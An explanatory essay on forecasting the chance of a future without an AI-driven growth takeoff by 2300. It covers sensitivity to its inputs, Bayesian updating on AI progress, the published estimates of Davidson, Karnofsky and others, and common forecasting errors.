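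Growth theory suggested an S0 between one-quarter and one-third. With S0 at 0.3 and the intermediate values of A and E, the probability of the no-takeoff future is 19 percent if S1 is 0.2, 26 percent if it is 0.4, and 34 percent if it is 0.6. All three are below the 38 percent in the table because the table uses an S of 0.5, which is higher than the theory supports.

S0 matters most to people who doubt that AGI will arrive. In the sceptical example, futures without AGI make up 74 percent of the probability that growth doesn't explode. For someone who expects a takeoff, 87 percent of that probability comes from futures where AGI arrives but growth doesn't explode, so their estimate depends mostly on S1, about which there is very little evidence.

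### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the intermediate view and changes one input at a time. The range for S begins at 0.25, near the lower estimate from growth theory.

| Input changed | Range | No-takeoff future |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 to 0.97 | 44 to 31 percent |
| E | 0.2 to 0.8 | 44 to 26 percent |
| S | 0.25 to 0.6 | 19 to 46 percent |

S has the largest effect on the result, which can't exceed S even if AGI is impossible. A proof that nobody can build AGI would raise the intermediate estimate only from 38 to 50 percent, or from 23 to 30 percent if S is 0.3. So anyone defending steady growth until 2300 needs good answers about falling populations and the difficulty of research at least as much as arguments against AI.

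The order of importance is different for someone who already expects a takeoff. Lowering E by 10 percentage points raises their result by about 4 points, while raising S by 10 points raises it by only about 2. The most important question for them is whether an economy with AGI would grow explosively.

### Updating on recent progress

The base rate from other technologies left a 57 percent chance of no AGI by 2300, without using any evidence about what AI systems can do. To include that evidence, one can turn the 57 percent into odds of 57 to 43 and divide by a Bayes factor. If the progress so far is three times as likely in a world where AGI arrives before 2300 as in one where it doesn't, the new odds are

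(57 / 43) / 3 = 0.44

which is a probability of 0.44 / 1.44, or 31 percent.

| How much likelier the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2300 | Chance of no AGI by 2300 |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 57 percent |
| 3 times | 31 percent |
| 10 times | 12 percent |
| 100 times | 1 percent |

Choosing the factor is hard because nobody can rerun history to see how often AI progresses this far and then stalls for centuries. A factor of 10 means that, if AGI weren't going to arrive before 2300, systems like today's had at most a 10 percent chance of existing by now. A factor of 100 lowers that limit to 1 percent, which seems too low, since machines might do mathematics and programming very well while still lacking something that takes centuries to find. A factor between 3 and 10 is easier to defend.

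The factor also has to be an average over every possible arrival date before 2300, because today's systems are much less surprising if AGI is coming in 2040 than if it is coming in 2250. The base rate gives a 17 percent chance of AGI by 2100, a 26 percent chance of AGI between 2100 and 2300, and a 57 percent chance of no AGI by 2300. Suppose that, compared with no AGI by 2300, the evidence is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2100 and equally likely if it arrives between 2100 and 2300. The average factor is then about 4.5, and the chance of no AGI by 2300 falls to 23 percent, rather than the 12 percent that a factor of ten for every date would give.

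Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence several times. Longer time horizons, better mathematics scores, success at unfamiliar games and AI-written code all result partly from the same improvements in the same few models. If someone gives each of these four results a factor of 3 and multiplies them, the product is 81 and the chance of no AGI by 2300 falls below 2 percent. If the first result keeps its factor of 3 but each of the others adds only a factor of 1.3, the product is 6.6 and the chance is 17 percent. A useful check is to ask how much the next result would surprise someone who knew only the first.

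Surveys need the same care, because the experts have seen the test scores too. Their forecasts add evidence only to the extent that the experts know something else or judge the scores better. The sceptical evidence also overlaps. Official growth forecasts, economists' survey answers and bond prices probably all reflect the same 150 years of steady growth, so they aren't three independent reasons to expect that growth to continue.

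Even a large update about AGI changes the final result only modestly. If E is 0.4 and S is 0.5, lowering the chance of no AGI from 57 to 12 percent lowers the probability of the no-takeoff future from 41 to 32 percent.

### Published estimates

Davidson concluded in 2021 that the chance of explosive growth this century was above 10 percent. He put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time above 30 percent, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth above one-third. In an appendix, he gave a tentative best guess of about 30 percent for explosive growth, and said that on a different day he might have answered 15 or 60.

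| Growth of world output per person before 2100 | Davidson's probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30 percent a year for more than ten years | About 30 percent |
| Above 5 percent for more than 20 years, without an explosion | About 8 percent |
| Average of 1.5 to 5 percent | About 25 percent |
| Average below 1.5 percent | About 40 percent |

*The figures add up to 103 percent because he rounded them.*

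If no explosion occurs, these numbers give a 34 percent chance of growth in the 1.5 to 5 percent range. That is the closest published counterpart to S, but it only covers the period to 2100. Davidson says his lowest category roughly corresponds to frontier growth below 1 percent a year, so his lower limit is close to the one for the no-takeoff future. His upper limit is higher, and growth would have to stay in range for another 200 years, so his S for 2300 would presumably be well below 34 percent.

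To estimate when AI would be capable enough, he imagined a "virtual worker" that could do anything a top-quality person could do remotely. He set a deadline of 2080 so that growth would have time to accelerate before 2100, although he thought the acceleration would probably take years, not decades. His own base rates gave a 15 percent chance of human-level AI by 2080, Cotra's draft gave about 70 percent, and he would have said about 45 percent based on surveys alone. He also thought there was less than a 50 percent chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30 percent growth.

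Davidson built a separate model that extends past 2100 and uses only the history of world output. Each time output grows by 60 percent, the model picks a past change in the growth rate at random, favouring recent ones, and applies it again. It gives a 50 percent chance of explosive growth by 2093, a 70 percent chance by 2200, and a 15 percent chance that explosive growth never happens. The chance of no explosive growth by 2300 is therefore between 15 and 30 percent.

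Davidson doesn't take the exact numbers seriously. They assume that the theory behind accelerating growth is correct, and they depend on how much weight recent history gets. Giving much less weight to older data moves the median date to around the 2270s, though he considers such a steep discount unreasonable. Like Roodman's model, this one leaves out the fall in birth rates, so its dates are probably too early unless AI restores the old feedback loop.

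Karnofsky gave higher figures in 2021: more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. They refer to AI that could automate essentially all the work needed to speed up science and technology, so they are closer to A than to the chance of an explosion. He thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that humans would soon afterwards stop being the main force in world events. Multiplying that by his two-thirds figure gives at least about one-third for this century, close to Davidson's 30 percent. But they worked at the same organisation and used much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would be.

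In their 2023 debate, Clancy put the probability of something close to E at 10 to 20 percent, and Besiroglu put it at 65 percent. If A is 0.9 and S is 0.5, the middle of Clancy's range gives a 43 percent chance of the no-takeoff future, and Besiroglu's figure gives 21 percent. Two people who agree about when AGI will arrive can therefore still differ by a factor of two on the probability of that future.

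### Common errors

If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, how much more likely a delay of centuries becomes depends on the earlier forecast. In the yearly base-rate model, the chance of no AGI by 2300 rises only from 57 to 58 percent. A forecaster who had been confident of an early date should change more. Someone who gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030, and a 10 percent chance of not arriving by 2300, should raise the 10 percent to 20, which still leaves a delay of centuries unlikely.

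The history of failed predictions of human-level AI is also shorter than many people assume. Karnofsky cites a review that found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility after that. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. Those programs disappointed many buyers, but that doesn't count as another failed forecast of human-level AI.

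Another mistake is to count one obstacle twice. A worldwide ban could stop people from building AGI, which lowers A, or let them build it but not use it widely, which lowers E. Someone who gives a ban a 20 percent chance shouldn't subtract its full effect from both. The same applies to high running costs, which already lower A because the definition of AGI includes cost.

Averaging different people's estimates of A and E before multiplying can also give a misleading result. Suppose one person uses an easy definition of AGI and sets A at 0.9 and E at 0.1, while another uses a demanding definition and sets A at 0.1 and E at 0.9. Both think an explosion has a 9 percent chance, but averaging their inputs first makes A and E both 0.5, which raises the chance to 25 percent. Averaging each person's final probability is safer.
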